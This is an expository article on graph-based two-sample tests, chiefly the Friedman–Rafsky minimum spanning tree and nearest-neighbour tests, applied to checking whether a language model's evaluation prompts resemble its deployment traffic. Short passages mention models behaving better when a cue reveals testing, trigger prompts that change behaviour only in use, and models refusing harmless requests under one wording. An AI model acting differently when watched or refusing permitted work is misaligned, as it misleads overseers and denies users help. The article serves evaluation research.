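# Graph-based two-sample tests for checking whether evaluation prompts match deployment traffic

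## What it means for test prompts to match real use

A graph-based two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. The analyst pools the collections, links each item to a few others that resemble it, and counts how many links run from one collection to the other. Fewer links cross when the distributions differ, because items then tend to link to others from their own collection. Developers can use the test to check whether the prompts they use to evaluate a language model resemble the prompts that people send to it.

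Developers test a model on a list of prompts, called the evaluation set, before release and often again afterwards. Deployment traffic consists of the prompts that users and programs send to the model in real use. A developer who reports that a model failed on two evaluation prompts in a thousand usually wants readers to expect a similar failure rate in use. That expectation is reasonable only if the evaluation set resembles the traffic. The central question about graph-based tests in this setting is whether they can certify that resemblance.

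### Failure rates in testing and in use

Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of prompts in deployment traffic. Let h(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x, where a failure may be a wrong answer, a harmful answer or any other output the evaluator counts as a failure. A test estimates E_Q h, the average of h under Q, but the failure rate users experience is E_P h, the average under P.

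Suppose a model fails on 60% of prompts that contain a pasted medical record and on 0.1% of all others. One test prompt in a thousand contains such a record. In traffic the share is 30%, because a hospital chain has adopted the model. Then

E_Q h = 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0016

E_P h = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.001 ≈ 0.181

The model fails on 0.16% of test prompts and on 18% of real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the limiting case. Suppose the model fails on exactly the prompts in a set A, where Q(A), the probability of A under the test distribution, is arbitrarily small and P(A), its probability in deployment, is arbitrarily close to one. The test average E_Q h is then near zero and the deployment average E_P h is near one, so a low E_Q h by itself puts no limit on E_P h.

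More test prompts make the estimate of E_Q h more precise, but they don't bring E_Q h any closer to the corresponding value under P. Kaur calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts puts the harm rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but that is the rate under Q. In the hospital example, 520 test prompts have a 59% chance of containing no medical records. The same limit applies to a more careful reading of benchmark scores. *New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. That universe still consists of questions like the benchmark's, which may not be what users ask.

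A better analysis of the same test results cannot close the gap either. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that behave alike except on certain trigger prompts, which have probability ε in testing and δ in use. Let L be the difference in expected loss between trigger prompts and the rest. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the deployment failure rate from m random test prompts has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. With the hospital figures and 520 prompts, this lower bound is about 2.7 percentage points. If the evaluation set can never contain a trigger, ε is zero and the bound stays at δL/4 however many prompts the evaluator adds. Triggers can be ordinary conditions. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car that its makers tested mostly on clear roads and sold to someone who lives in a snowy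 area.

The evaluator in that proof has no sample of deployment inputs, but a developer with traffic logs does, and can at least check whether the evaluation prompts resemble the logged ones.

All of this assumes that h is the same function in testing and in use. For that to hold, x has to represent everything the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and attached files. If a model behaves better when some cue in the input reveals that it is being tested, the cue is part of x, and Q and P differ in how often it occurs.

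### The total variation bound

The most direct link between Q and P is a limit on how far apart they lie. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An event here is any set of prompts, such as those that contain a medical record, or those in Portuguese that run past 500 words. Because h lies between 0 and 1,

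|E_P h − E_Q h| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The bound holds because the difference on the left is the sum over all prompts of h(x)(P(x) − Q(x)). This sum is largest when h equals 1 on every prompt that is more common in traffic than in the test and 0 on every other prompt. The sum then equals the difference between the first group's probabilities under P and Q, which is the largest such difference for any event. Swapping P and Q proves the bound for the opposite sign. The same bound, for success rates, appears in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training models to reason. It comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the founding results of that field bound the error on the new data by the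 error on the old data, plus a distance between the distributions and a term for any change in the correct labels.

In the hospital example, if the two distributions differ only in the share of medical records, the total variation distance is 0.3 − 0.001 = 0.299. The actual gap in failure rates is 0.179. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible h, but this also makes it useful. A developer who knew the distance was 0.01 could apply any failure rate from the test to traffic with an error of at most one percentage point, including rates of failures that nobody had thought of when writing the test. For rare harms, however, one percentage point is a large error, since a test rate of 0.01% would be compatible with a rate of 1.01% in use.

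This distance can't be estimated by counting matching prompts in two samples. Samples of free text share few prompts word for word, so the count would put the distance near 1 even if P and Q were identical. One remedy is to sort prompts into a fixed, finite number of cells, say by language and task, and compare the share of prompts in each cell across the two samples. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses this approach and states when it suffices. If h varies by no more than ζ within any cell, it can be split into a part that is constant on each cell and a remainder between 0 and ζ. The gap in failure rates is then at most the total variation distance between the cell shares plus ζ. This bound is useful only if ζ is small. A single cell for "medical questions" would make ζ large if the model handles general questions well and pasted records badly.

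Cells can also be used to correct for differences between P and Q. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) reweights test scores by how often each profile of prompt occurs in deployment, assuming that outcomes within a profile follow the same distribution in testing and deployment. For the hospital, this would mean multiplying the failure rate on medical records by 0.3 instead of 0.001, which gives the right answer of 18%. The correction also requires test prompts with medical records, and a set of 520 prompts would contain only about 0.5 of these on average.

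### What an embedding keeps and what it loses

Graph-based tests replace hand-made cells with distances between embeddings. An embedding is a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, that a trained model (the encoder) assigns to a text so that similar texts get nearby vectors. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

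If P and Q are equal, their embeddings also have equal distributions, because the encoder treats every prompt the same way regardless of its source. So proving that the embedding distributions differ also proves that P and Q differ. But P and Q can differ even when their embedding distributions are equal, most plainly because of truncation. According to the documentation on Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* page, this small encoder, which Kaur uses to compare benchmarks with real queries, cuts off input after 256 word pieces by default. Two prompts that begin with the same long contract therefore get identical vectors even if one ends with "summarise this" and the other with "find a way to break this".

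Short prompts can also score as very similar when their meanings differ. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audits software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. One pair of instructions, for participants who report chest tightness, began "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The software approved all 56 rewrites in the audit that changed the meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98.

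Prompts that resemble each other can draw different answers, which causes errors in semantic caches, programs that save money by reusing a model's stored answer when a new prompt is similar to an old one. Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026), in *MVR-cache*, show a prompt that asks about a favourable review of an adult crime drama. Its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity contains an unfavourable review of the same sort of drama, and the model answers the two differently. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription". On the benchmarks they study, a loose similarity threshold returns a wrong answer on 11–34% of requests, although their human check suggests that faulty labels inflate these figures. Models can also respond differently to prompts with the same meaning. Anonto, Al Nahiyan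 and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, find models that refuse one wording of a harmless request and accept a close paraphrase, though they set the similarity cut-off for a paraphrase at only 0.60, so some of those pairs may differ in more than wording.

How much information is lost depends on the encoder. Frias compares nine encoder configurations on pairs of sentences with matched overlap in wording. The two strongest scored 0.79 to 0.90 at distinguishing reversals from paraphrases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The configuration in the audited product scored at chance overall. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models map different prompts to different hidden states, the internal vectors they compute while processing text. But a graph of near neighbours uses only distances, so two prompts with distinct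 vectors can still be each other's nearest neighbour.

In *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014) prove a bound that connects edge counts to classifier failures. If the correct labels do not change, the error rate after deployment is at most the error rate on the original data plus 2√D, where D is the Henze–Penrose divergence. For equal samples with densities f and g, D is 1 − 2∫fg/(f+g), which is 0 when the densities coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. The share of edges that cross between the samples provides an estimate of D. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the total variation distance between f and g is at most √D. Even with this tighter bound, guaranteeing that the error rate rises by no more than five percentage points requires D to be at most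 0.0025.

The larger obstacle is that the theorem concerns decisions that depend only on the feature vector, while a language model takes the prompt itself as input. The average failure rate among prompts that share a vector v may differ between P and Q, even if the embedding distributions match perfectly.

### The two-sample problem and the permutation test

The two-sample problem is to decide, from a sample of test prompts and a sample of traffic, whether to reject the claim that both come from the same distribution. This claim, written P = Q, is called the null hypothesis. A test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, such as the number of between-sample edges, which join a test prompt to a real one. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. Rejecting the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05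 or less is called testing at level 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of wrongly reporting a difference is then at most 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a specified difference when it exists, such as when 30% of real prompts but 0.1% of test prompts contain medical records.

A permutation test computes the p-value by shuffling the labels "test" and "traffic" over the pooled prompts. It relies on exchangeability, meaning the joint distribution of the prompts stays the same under any such shuffle. Prompts drawn independently from a single distribution are exchangeable.

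In a small example, three test prompts and three real ones lie in a row in embedding space, with the test prompts on the left, and a graph joins each prompt to the next. Only one of the five edges runs between the samples. There are 20 ways to assign three "test" labels among six prompts, and they produce three between-sample edges on average. Only two of them, the observed labelling and its mirror image, produce just one, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Even perfect separation of these six prompts would therefore not lead to rejection at level 0.05. With thousands of prompts, there are too many labellings to list, so the analyst draws, say, 999 random shuffles of the labels, counts the number k that produce no more between-sample edges than the observed labels, and takes (k + 1)/1000 as the p-value.

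The graph doesn't depend on the labels, so it stays the same when they are shuffled. Under the null hypothesis, every labelling is equally likely, so the real one falls among the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds at any sample size and for any encoder, although a poor encoder reduces the test's power.

A permutation test's p-value can be wrong when the items are not exchangeable, meaning that their labels cannot be shuffled freely. Frias compares ten sentence pairs of opposite meaning with ten of the same meaning and finds that cosine similarity rates every opposite-meaning pair as more similar than every same-meaning pair. Shuffling the labels freely among the twenty pairs allows 184,756 labellings, of which two are this extreme, for a p-value of about 0.00001. But each opposite-meaning pair shares a starting sentence with a same-meaning pair, so labels can only be swapped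 within those ten matched sets. That leaves 1,024 labellings and a p-value of 0.002. Frias's conclusion survives the correction, but a result nearer the significance threshold might not have. Deployment traffic raises a similar problem when one user sends fifty versions of the same request.

### Detection, certification and prediction

A small p-value means only that the samples reveal a difference between P and Q. The test's power is the probability that they will reveal a difference that exists, and it can be low even when the samples seem large. Kaur gives an example from a related task, comparing two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, a test at level 0.05 has a power of 22.6%, so it misses this twofold difference more than three times in four. A power of 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

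Failing to reject P = Q does not show that P and Q are close, because a small sample or a weak encoder can also produce that result. An analyst who wants to certify closeness needs a procedure that presumes the distributions differ, such as an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that they differ by at least a stated margin.

Even a test that certified closeness would certify only that the embeddings are close, which may not predict how the model behaves. Some evidence suggests that shifts in prompts accompany shifts in performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models on real user prompts from one period, user group or region and tried them on prompts from another. These models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models fine-tuned on prompts from the matching setting,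 and for shifts between periods, the losses grew with the measured shift. The models were small, and the mismatch was between training prompts and use. A mismatch between test prompts and use does not change the model, but it distorts the developer's estimate of the failure rate by an amount that depends on whether h varies where P and Q differ.

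## The minimum spanning tree test of Friedman and Rafsky

The six-prompt example in the previous section joined each prompt to the next in a row. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and no natural order, so the analyst needs another rule for choosing edges. Friedman and Rafsky (1979), in *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests*, used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. Chen and Friedman (2013), in *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, describe earlier attempts to extend one-dimensional tests to several dimensions. One had a null distribution that depended on the unknown distribution of the data, and others needed sample sizes that grew exponentially with the dimension. Chen and Friedman call the 1979 test the first practical one for data of any dimension.

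The test is still in use. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026) includes it among 36 methods, and *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) uses it as a baseline for a newer detector.

### Building the tree and counting edges

Suppose a developer has m evaluation prompts and n prompts from deployment traffic, for a total of N = m + n. The test has five steps.

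1. Embed all the prompts with the same encoder and pool the N vectors.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of vectors.
3. Build the minimum spanning tree on the pooled vectors, ignoring the labels "test" and "traffic".
4. Put the labels back and count R, the number of between-sample edges.
5. Reject the claim that the two distributions are equal if R is smaller than shuffled labels would plausibly produce.

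A spanning tree connects all N points without forming a cycle, so it has N − 1 edges. The minimum spanning tree is the one whose edges have the smallest total length. *Observables of random spanning trees in random environment* (2025) describes the two best-known ways to find it. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the pairs of points from closest to farthest and joins each pair with an edge unless that would close a cycle. Prim's algorithm starts at any point and keeps adding the shortest edge from the current tree to a new point.

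For six points on a line at 0, 1, 3, 7, 12 and 20, Kruskal's algorithm first joins 0 to 1 and 1 to 3. It skips the next closest pair, 0 and 3, because they are already connected through 1. It then joins 3 to 7 and 7 to 12, skips two more pairs, and finally joins 12 to 20. The result is a path with five edges.

Two properties of the tree, which *DRtool* (2025) takes from the 1979 paper, help explain why the count is informative. The tree contains the edge from each point to its nearest neighbour. Deleting any edge splits the tree into two parts, and the deleted edge is the shortest link between them. Suppose an evaluation set includes 40 versions of one jailbreak template, all close together and far from everything else. The tree connects these prompts to one another with 39 within-sample edges and to the remaining prompts with a single edge. If the traffic contained similar prompts, they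 would be scattered among the 40, and many of the edges within this cluster would run between the samples.

The test rejects only when R is low. If a developer wrote test prompts by paraphrasing prompts in the traffic sample, each paraphrase would probably lie next to its source. R could then be unusually high, and the test would not reject.

The minimum spanning tree is unique when all the distances differ, which happens with probability one if the data come from continuous densities. Prompts often violate this condition because users resend the same text and programs fill in templates. Identical prompts are at distance zero from each other, so several trees can have the same total length. The analyst has to choose among them without using the labels, for instance by first putting the prompts in random order. The permutation test stays valid under any such rule, but a different order may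 give a different tree and a different p-value.

### The runs test in one dimension

When each item is a single number, the tree is the path through the sorted data, as in the six-point example. To see why, suppose the tree had an edge from a to c, with a point b between them. Deleting that edge would leave b connected to either a or c, and joining b to the other one would reconnect the tree with a shorter edge.

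Bhattacharya (2015), in *Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs*, notes that in this case the test reduces to the runs test of Wald and Wolfowitz. A run is an unbroken stretch of sorted data with the same label. If X marks a test prompt and Y a prompt from traffic, the sequence XXYXYY has four runs and three places where the label changes. Each change is a between-sample edge, so R such edges give R + 1 runs. The runs test rejects when there are too few runs, because samples from different distributions tend to occupy different parts of the line. In any tree, deleting the R between-sample edges likewise leaves R + 1 pieces, each with a single label. Friedman and Rafsky used the number of pieces as their statistic.

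The 20 labellings of the six-prompt path in the previous section divide as follows:

| Between-sample edges | Labellings | Share with this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.0 |

The first row contains the labellings XXXYYY and YYYXXX, which give the p-value of 0.1 from that example. With four points of each kind there are 70 labellings, so perfect separation gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. Four is therefore the smallest equal sample size at which the test on a path can reject at level 0.05.

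### The mean and variance of the count

For larger samples, the analyst can compute the mean and variance of R over all labellings without listing them. A random labelling puts different labels at the two ends of an edge with probability 2mn/(N(N − 1)). Multiplying by the N − 1 edges gives the mean:

E(R) = 2mn/N

The shape of the tree does not affect this mean. For the six points, the mean is 2 × 3 × 3/6 = 3, as in the table. For 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 traffic prompts, it is 1,000.

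The variance does depend on the shape of the tree. Let C be the number of pairs of edges that share a point. The formula from the 1979 paper, which Henze and Penrose (1999), in *On the Multivariate Runs Test*, also use, is

Var(R) = 2mn/(N(N − 1)) × { (2mn − N)/N + (C − N + 2)/((N − 2)(N − 3)) × [N(N − 1) − 4mn + 2] }

A path has N − 2 pairs of edges that share a point, the fewest possible for a tree. The second term in the curly brackets is therefore zero for a path and becomes important when some points have many edges. For the six points, the formula gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which matches the table.

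The square bracket equals (m − n)² − N + 2, so the second term matters most when the samples differ in size. Suppose two edges meet at a prompt a and lead to prompts b and c. Each is a between-sample edge if its other endpoint has the opposite label to a. If 75% of the pooled prompts come from traffic, each edge has about a 25% chance of being between-sample when a is from traffic, and about a 75% chance when a is a test prompt. The label of a raises or lowers both chances together, which makes R more variable. With samples of equal size, the chance is about 50% whichever label a has, so this effect disappears.

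A calculation with coin tosses shows how large the variance is for equal samples. Suppose a fair coin decided the label of each prompt. Starting at any prompt and moving outward along the tree, each edge leads to a new prompt, whose coin makes it a between-sample edge with probability one half, whatever the earlier coins showed. R would then have the same distribution as the number of heads in N − 1 tosses, with a variance of (N − 1)/4. Shuffling the labels differs slightly from tossing coins, because it keeps the two sample sizes fixed. For m = n, the exact formula becomes

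Var(R) = N/(2(N − 1)) × [ (N − 2)/2 − (C − N + 2)/(N − 3) ]

The first term in the brackets grows with N. The second stays small if no prompt has very many edges, so the variance is about N/4. With 2,000 prompts, the variance is about 500 and the standard deviation about 22.4.

The extreme exception is a star, in which one central prompt has an edge to every other prompt. With samples of equal size, exactly N/2 of those edges join prompts with opposite labels, however the labels are assigned. R therefore always equals N/2, so its variance is zero and the test can never reject the null hypothesis.

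For unequal samples, ignoring the shape of the tree can make the test reject too often. Suppose there are 500 test prompts and 1,500 from traffic, so the mean of R is 750. If the tree were a path, the standard deviation of R would be 16.8. Henze and Penrose tabulate the variance of the number of edges at a point in a minimum spanning tree on evenly scattered points. In very high dimensions this variance is 1.19, which raises the standard deviation of R to 19.8.

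### The normal approximation

Henze and Penrose prove that, when the two distributions are equal, the standardised count

Z = (R − 2mn/N)/√Var(R)

approaches a standard normal distribution as both samples grow in a fixed proportion. The limiting variance of R/√N depends on that proportion and on the dimension, but is the same for every distribution of the data. With equal samples it is 1/4 in every dimension. The analyst can therefore reject at level 0.05 when Z is below −1.645. With 1,000 prompts from each source, this means rejecting when R is 963 or less.

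*Third and Fourth Moment Phenomena for Monochromatic Edges* (Athreya, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for this approximation on any similarity graph when each label is drawn independently. For equal samples, cycles of four edges must be rare relative to the square of the number of edges. A tree meets this condition because it has no cycles. For unequal samples, sets of four edges meeting at one point must be rare relative to the square of the number of edges plus the number of edge pairs that share a point. A few prompts with very many edges can violate this condition. An analyst who finds such hubs in the tree can shuffle the labels instead of relying on the normal approximation. Each shuffle takes little computation because it requires only a new count over the tree's N − 1 edges.

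### What the share of between-sample edges converges to

Friedman and Rafsky expected their test to have power against differences of any kind, but they did not prove it. Henze and Penrose did so twenty years later. Let f be the density of the test embeddings, g the density of the traffic embeddings and λ = m/N the share of test prompts in the pool. As the samples grow, with λ approaching a fixed value between 0 and 1,

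R/N → 2λ(1 − λ) ∫ fg/(λf + (1 − λ)g)

where the integral runs over the whole embedding space.

The idea behind the proof is that in a large sample, most edges of the tree are very short, so both ends lie at nearly the same place x. A pooled prompt at x is a test prompt with probability λf/(λf + (1 − λ)g) and comes from traffic otherwise. The labels at the two ends of an edge are nearly independent once their positions are fixed, so the edge runs between the samples with probability

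2 × λf × (1 − λ)g/(λf + (1 − λ)g)²

The tree has about one edge per prompt, so averaging this probability over the pooled density λf + (1 − λ)g gives the limit.

For equal samples, λ is one half and the limit simplifies to ∫fg/(f + g). Since

fg/(f + g) = (f + g)/4 − (f − g)²/(4(f + g))

and each density integrates to 1, the limiting share is

1/2 − (1/4)∫(f − g)²/(f + g)

The last integral is never negative, and it is zero only if f and g are equal almost everywhere. Half of the edges therefore run between the samples when the distributions are equal, and fewer than half do when they differ. Subtracting twice the limiting share from 1 gives the Henze–Penrose divergence from the previous section, which can also be written in terms of the squared difference:

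D = 1 − 2∫fg/(f + g) = (1/2)∫(f − g)²/(f + g)

An analyst can estimate D from the tree as 1 − RN/(2mn), without estimating either density. For samples of equal size, the estimate is 1 − 2R/N. Berisha and colleagues prove that it converges to a version of D that depends on the sample proportions. The estimate can be negative, because R can exceed its mean by chance.

The hospital example from the previous section gives a sense of scale. Medical records make up 0.1% of test prompts and 30% of traffic. Suppose that the encoder places these records in a region of their own and that the other prompts have the same distribution in both sources. Then

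∫fg/(f + g) = (0.001 × 0.3)/0.301 + (0.999 × 0.7)/1.699 ≈ 0.413

and D is about 0.175. With 1,000 prompts from each source, the expected number of between-sample edges is about 825, far below the threshold of 963, so the test would almost certainly detect the difference.

The total variation distance is at least D and, as the previous section noted, at most √D. The lower limit follows from a bound by Berisha and colleagues on the error of the best possible classifier for two equally common classes, because that error is half of one minus the total variation distance. In the hospital example, the distance is 0.299, which lies between D = 0.175 and √D = 0.418.

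### Consistency in a fixed dimension

A test is consistent if its power approaches 1 against any fixed difference as the samples grow. For the Friedman–Rafsky test with equal samples, this follows from the limits above. If f and g differ, the share of between-sample edges approaches a value below one half. The test rejects at level 0.05 when the share is below about 1/2 − 0.82/√N. This threshold rises to one half as N grows, so the observed share falls below it for large enough N. Bhattacharya extends the result to a broad class of graphs in which adding distant points does not change the edges at a given point.

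The proof keeps the dimension fixed and lets the number of prompts grow without limit, so it does not show how many prompts are enough. If medical records made up 3% of traffic instead of 30%, the expected count with 1,000 prompts from each source would be about 986, well within the range expected by chance, yet the failure rate in traffic would be about 12 times the rate in testing. The count can also stay near its null mean in high dimensions when two distributions differ mainly in spread.

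Small samples tend to make the distributions look more alike than they are. In a simulation by Berisha and colleagues with two well-separated normal distributions in eight dimensions, the share of between-sample edges averaged 4.1% with 100 points, 2.2% with 500 and 1.9% with 1,000. When points are sparse, edges are longer, and some connect regions that a larger sample would keep apart. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (2018) bounds the error of the estimated divergence for smooth densities, and the bound depends on both dimension and sample size. Prompt embeddings have many more than eight dimensions, so the bias may shrink more slowly as the sample grows.

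This bias could lead a developer to certify an evaluation set that does not resemble traffic. Random error is also a problem. When the distributions are equal, the estimate of D has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, or 0.022 with 2,000 prompts. Even if R were exactly 1,000, a true D of about 0.037 would be plausible at the usual 5% level, before allowing for bias. The total variation distance could then be as high as √0.037, or 0.19. As the previous section showed, using this bound to keep the change in a failure rate below five percentage points requires a D of at most 0.0025.

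The theorem also assumes that the embeddings have densities in Euclidean space. Many encoders scale their vectors to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, where no such density exists. A small patch of a sphere is almost flat, so the argument about short edges should carry over to densities on the surface. Exact duplicates are harder to handle, because the tree connects them with zero-length edges chosen by the tie-breaking rule. Neither problem affects the level of the permutation test.

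### Using several trees

A single tree uses N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 distances. Friedman and Rafsky also considered denser graphs, including the k-minimum spanning tree, which is the union of k trees. The first is the minimum spanning tree, and each later one is the shortest spanning tree that uses none of the earlier trees' edges. The combined graph has k(N − 1) edges. The mean number of between-sample edges becomes 2kmn/N, and the permutation test works as before.

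More edges can increase power because they average out more of the chance variation. With samples of equal size and few trees, a divergence of D lowers the count by about DkN/2, while the standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about √(kN)/2. If the additional edges are still short, the drop is therefore about D√(kN) standard deviations, and five trees would give a signal about 2.2 (√5) times as strong as one tree.

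Chen and Friedman tested this on normal data, with 50 points in each sample and distributions that differed only in their means. They compared the tree-based tests with Hotelling's test, the classical test for a difference in means. The table gives the number of rejections at level 0.05 in 100 trials.

| Dimensions | Distance between means | One tree | Three trees | Five trees | Hotelling's test |
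|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 22 | 35 | 40 | 77 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12 | 35 | 47 | 71 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 37 | 67 | 73 | 76 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 61 | 85 | 92 | 26 |

Using five trees gave more power than using one in every row. Hotelling's test was much more powerful than either in low dimensions, where its assumptions suit the data and it has few quantities to estimate. In 90 dimensions it requires estimating a large covariance matrix from 100 points, and even the one-tree test had more power. The distance between the means also increases down the table, so the rows do not show how power changes with dimension alone.

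Adding trees eventually stops helping, because later trees contain longer edges, which are less informative about whether two prompts are similar. At the extreme, a graph that joins every pair has mn between-sample edges under every labelling, so the test has no power. Chen and Friedman suggest starting with five trees when the samples number in the hundreds. The analyst should fix k before looking at the results, because trying several values and reporting the smallest p-value raises the probability of a false alarm above the stated level.

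### Euclidean and cosine distance

For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity lead to the same tree. If a and b are two such vectors, then

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so a higher cosine always means a smaller distance. The algorithms of Kruskal and Prim use only the order of the distances, and both measures put the pairs in the same order. The k-minimum spanning tree is also the same, as are the count and the p-value.

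If an encoder produces vectors of different lengths, the choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can change the result. By Euclidean distance, (1, 0) is closer to (1, 1), at distance 1, than to (4, 0), at distance 3. By cosine similarity, (1, 0) and (4, 0) are identical because they point in the same direction.

Chen and Friedman note that the test works with any measure of dissimilarity, and the permutation test keeps its level whichever measure is used. However, the consistency proof is for Euclidean distance. Using cosine similarity is equivalent to scaling every vector to length 1 before building the tree, so a test based on it cannot detect evaluation prompts that differ from traffic only in the lengths of their vectors.

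## Tests based on nearest neighbours and on matched pairs

A spanning tree has to connect all the prompts, so it contains some long edges between dissimilar prompts. The nearest-neighbour test links each prompt only to the few prompts closest to it, and the cross-match test pairs each prompt with exactly one other. Otherwise both tests follow the same steps as the tree test.

### Counting neighbours from the same sample

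Schilling (1986, *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors*) and Henze (1988, *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test*) developed the nearest-neighbour test. The analyst pools the m evaluation prompts and the n traffic prompts, finds the k nearest neighbours of each of the N = m + n prompts, and computes T, the share of these kN neighbours that come from the same sample as the prompt. The test rejects the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution when T is large.

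The graph has an arrow from each prompt to each of its k nearest neighbours, which may not have an arrow back. Take the six points at 0, 1, 3, 7, 12 and 20 from the previous section, with k = 1. The points at 0 and 1 point to each other, while 3 points to 1, 7 to 3, 12 to 7 and 20 to 12. If the first three are test prompts and the rest are traffic, five of the six arrows stay within a sample. Of the 20 possible labellings, only this one and the one with the labels swapped keep at least five arrows within a sample, so the p-value is 2/20, the same as for the tree. Some papers, such as *A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (2015), use an undirected version of the graph, which has one edge between 0 and 1 where Schilling counts two arrows.

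The mean of T over all labellings is easy to find. After shuffling, the neighbour of a test prompt is equally likely to be any of the other N − 1 prompts, of which m − 1 are test prompts. The same argument for traffic gives

E(T) = [m(m − 1) + n(n − 1)]/(N(N − 1))

whatever k is and whatever the graph looks like. For the six points this is 0.4. For 1,000 prompts from each source it is 0.49975, slightly below one half because no prompt is its own neighbour.

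The permutation test works as it does for the tree, and *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016) describes the steps for this graph. Repeated prompts need a rule for ties. Schilling ranks equally distant neighbours at random, so a prompt with 50 exact copies gets k of them, chosen at random, as its neighbours.

For any fixed k, T converges to one minus the limit that Henze and Penrose found for the share of between-sample edges in the tree. The two tests therefore estimate the same divergence. In the hospital example, with samples of equal size, T approaches 0.587.

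Using more neighbours makes T less variable. Schilling applied the test to 50 flowers from each of two similar iris species, using only sepal length and width. T was 0.600 with k = 3 and 0.615 with k = 10, but its distance from the null mean rose from 2.7 to 5.5 standard deviations. Another comparison simulated 100 points from each of two normal distributions in ten dimensions, with means one unit apart. The permutation test detected the difference in 47% of trials with k = 1 and 76% with k = 3. Much denser graphs can increase power further. *Limiting distributions of graph-based test statistics on sparse and dense graphs* (2021) reports a setting in which the plain edge count had more power with 50 spanning trees than with five.

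### When the normal approximation holds

Henze proved that for fixed k the count has a normal limit that does not depend on the common distribution of the data. For samples of equal size, the variance of T is approximately

(1 + v)/(4kN)

where v is the share of arrows that have a partner in the opposite direction. Schilling tabulated the limits of this variance and found that the approximation worked well with roughly 50 to 100 pooled points in up to three dimensions, and adequately with about 200 points in ten.

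The tabulated values can mislead for embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. For k = 3, the high-dimensional limit in Schilling's table corresponds to v ≈ 0.69. With 1,000 prompts from each source, the standard deviation of T would then be 0.0084, and the test would reject above 0.514. But Schilling noticed that mutual neighbours become rarer than the limit implies as the dimension grows. Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, proves for k = 1 and points from a spherical normal distribution that v falls to zero when the dimension grows in proportion to log N. With v = 0 the threshold would be 0.510, so an analyst who used the table would lose some power. Counting the mutual arrows in the actual graph avoids this loss.

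In October 2026, Athreya and colleagues settled how large k may be for the undirected graph. They assume that each prompt is labelled independently, so the sample sizes are random. If the samples make up unequal shares of the pool, the count's distribution approaches a normal distribution however fast k grows. If the shares are equal, this holds when k is fixed or grows more slowly than N.

The reason for the difference is easiest to see at the extreme, where k is so large that every prompt has an edge to every other. If S prompts receive the label "test", the number of between-sample edges is

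S(N − S) = N²/4 − (S − N/2)²

If a fair coin decides each label, S − N/2 is close to normal, so the count varies like the square of a normal variable and is far from normal. But if the coin is biased, S stays away from N/2, so the count is almost linear in S and close to normal.

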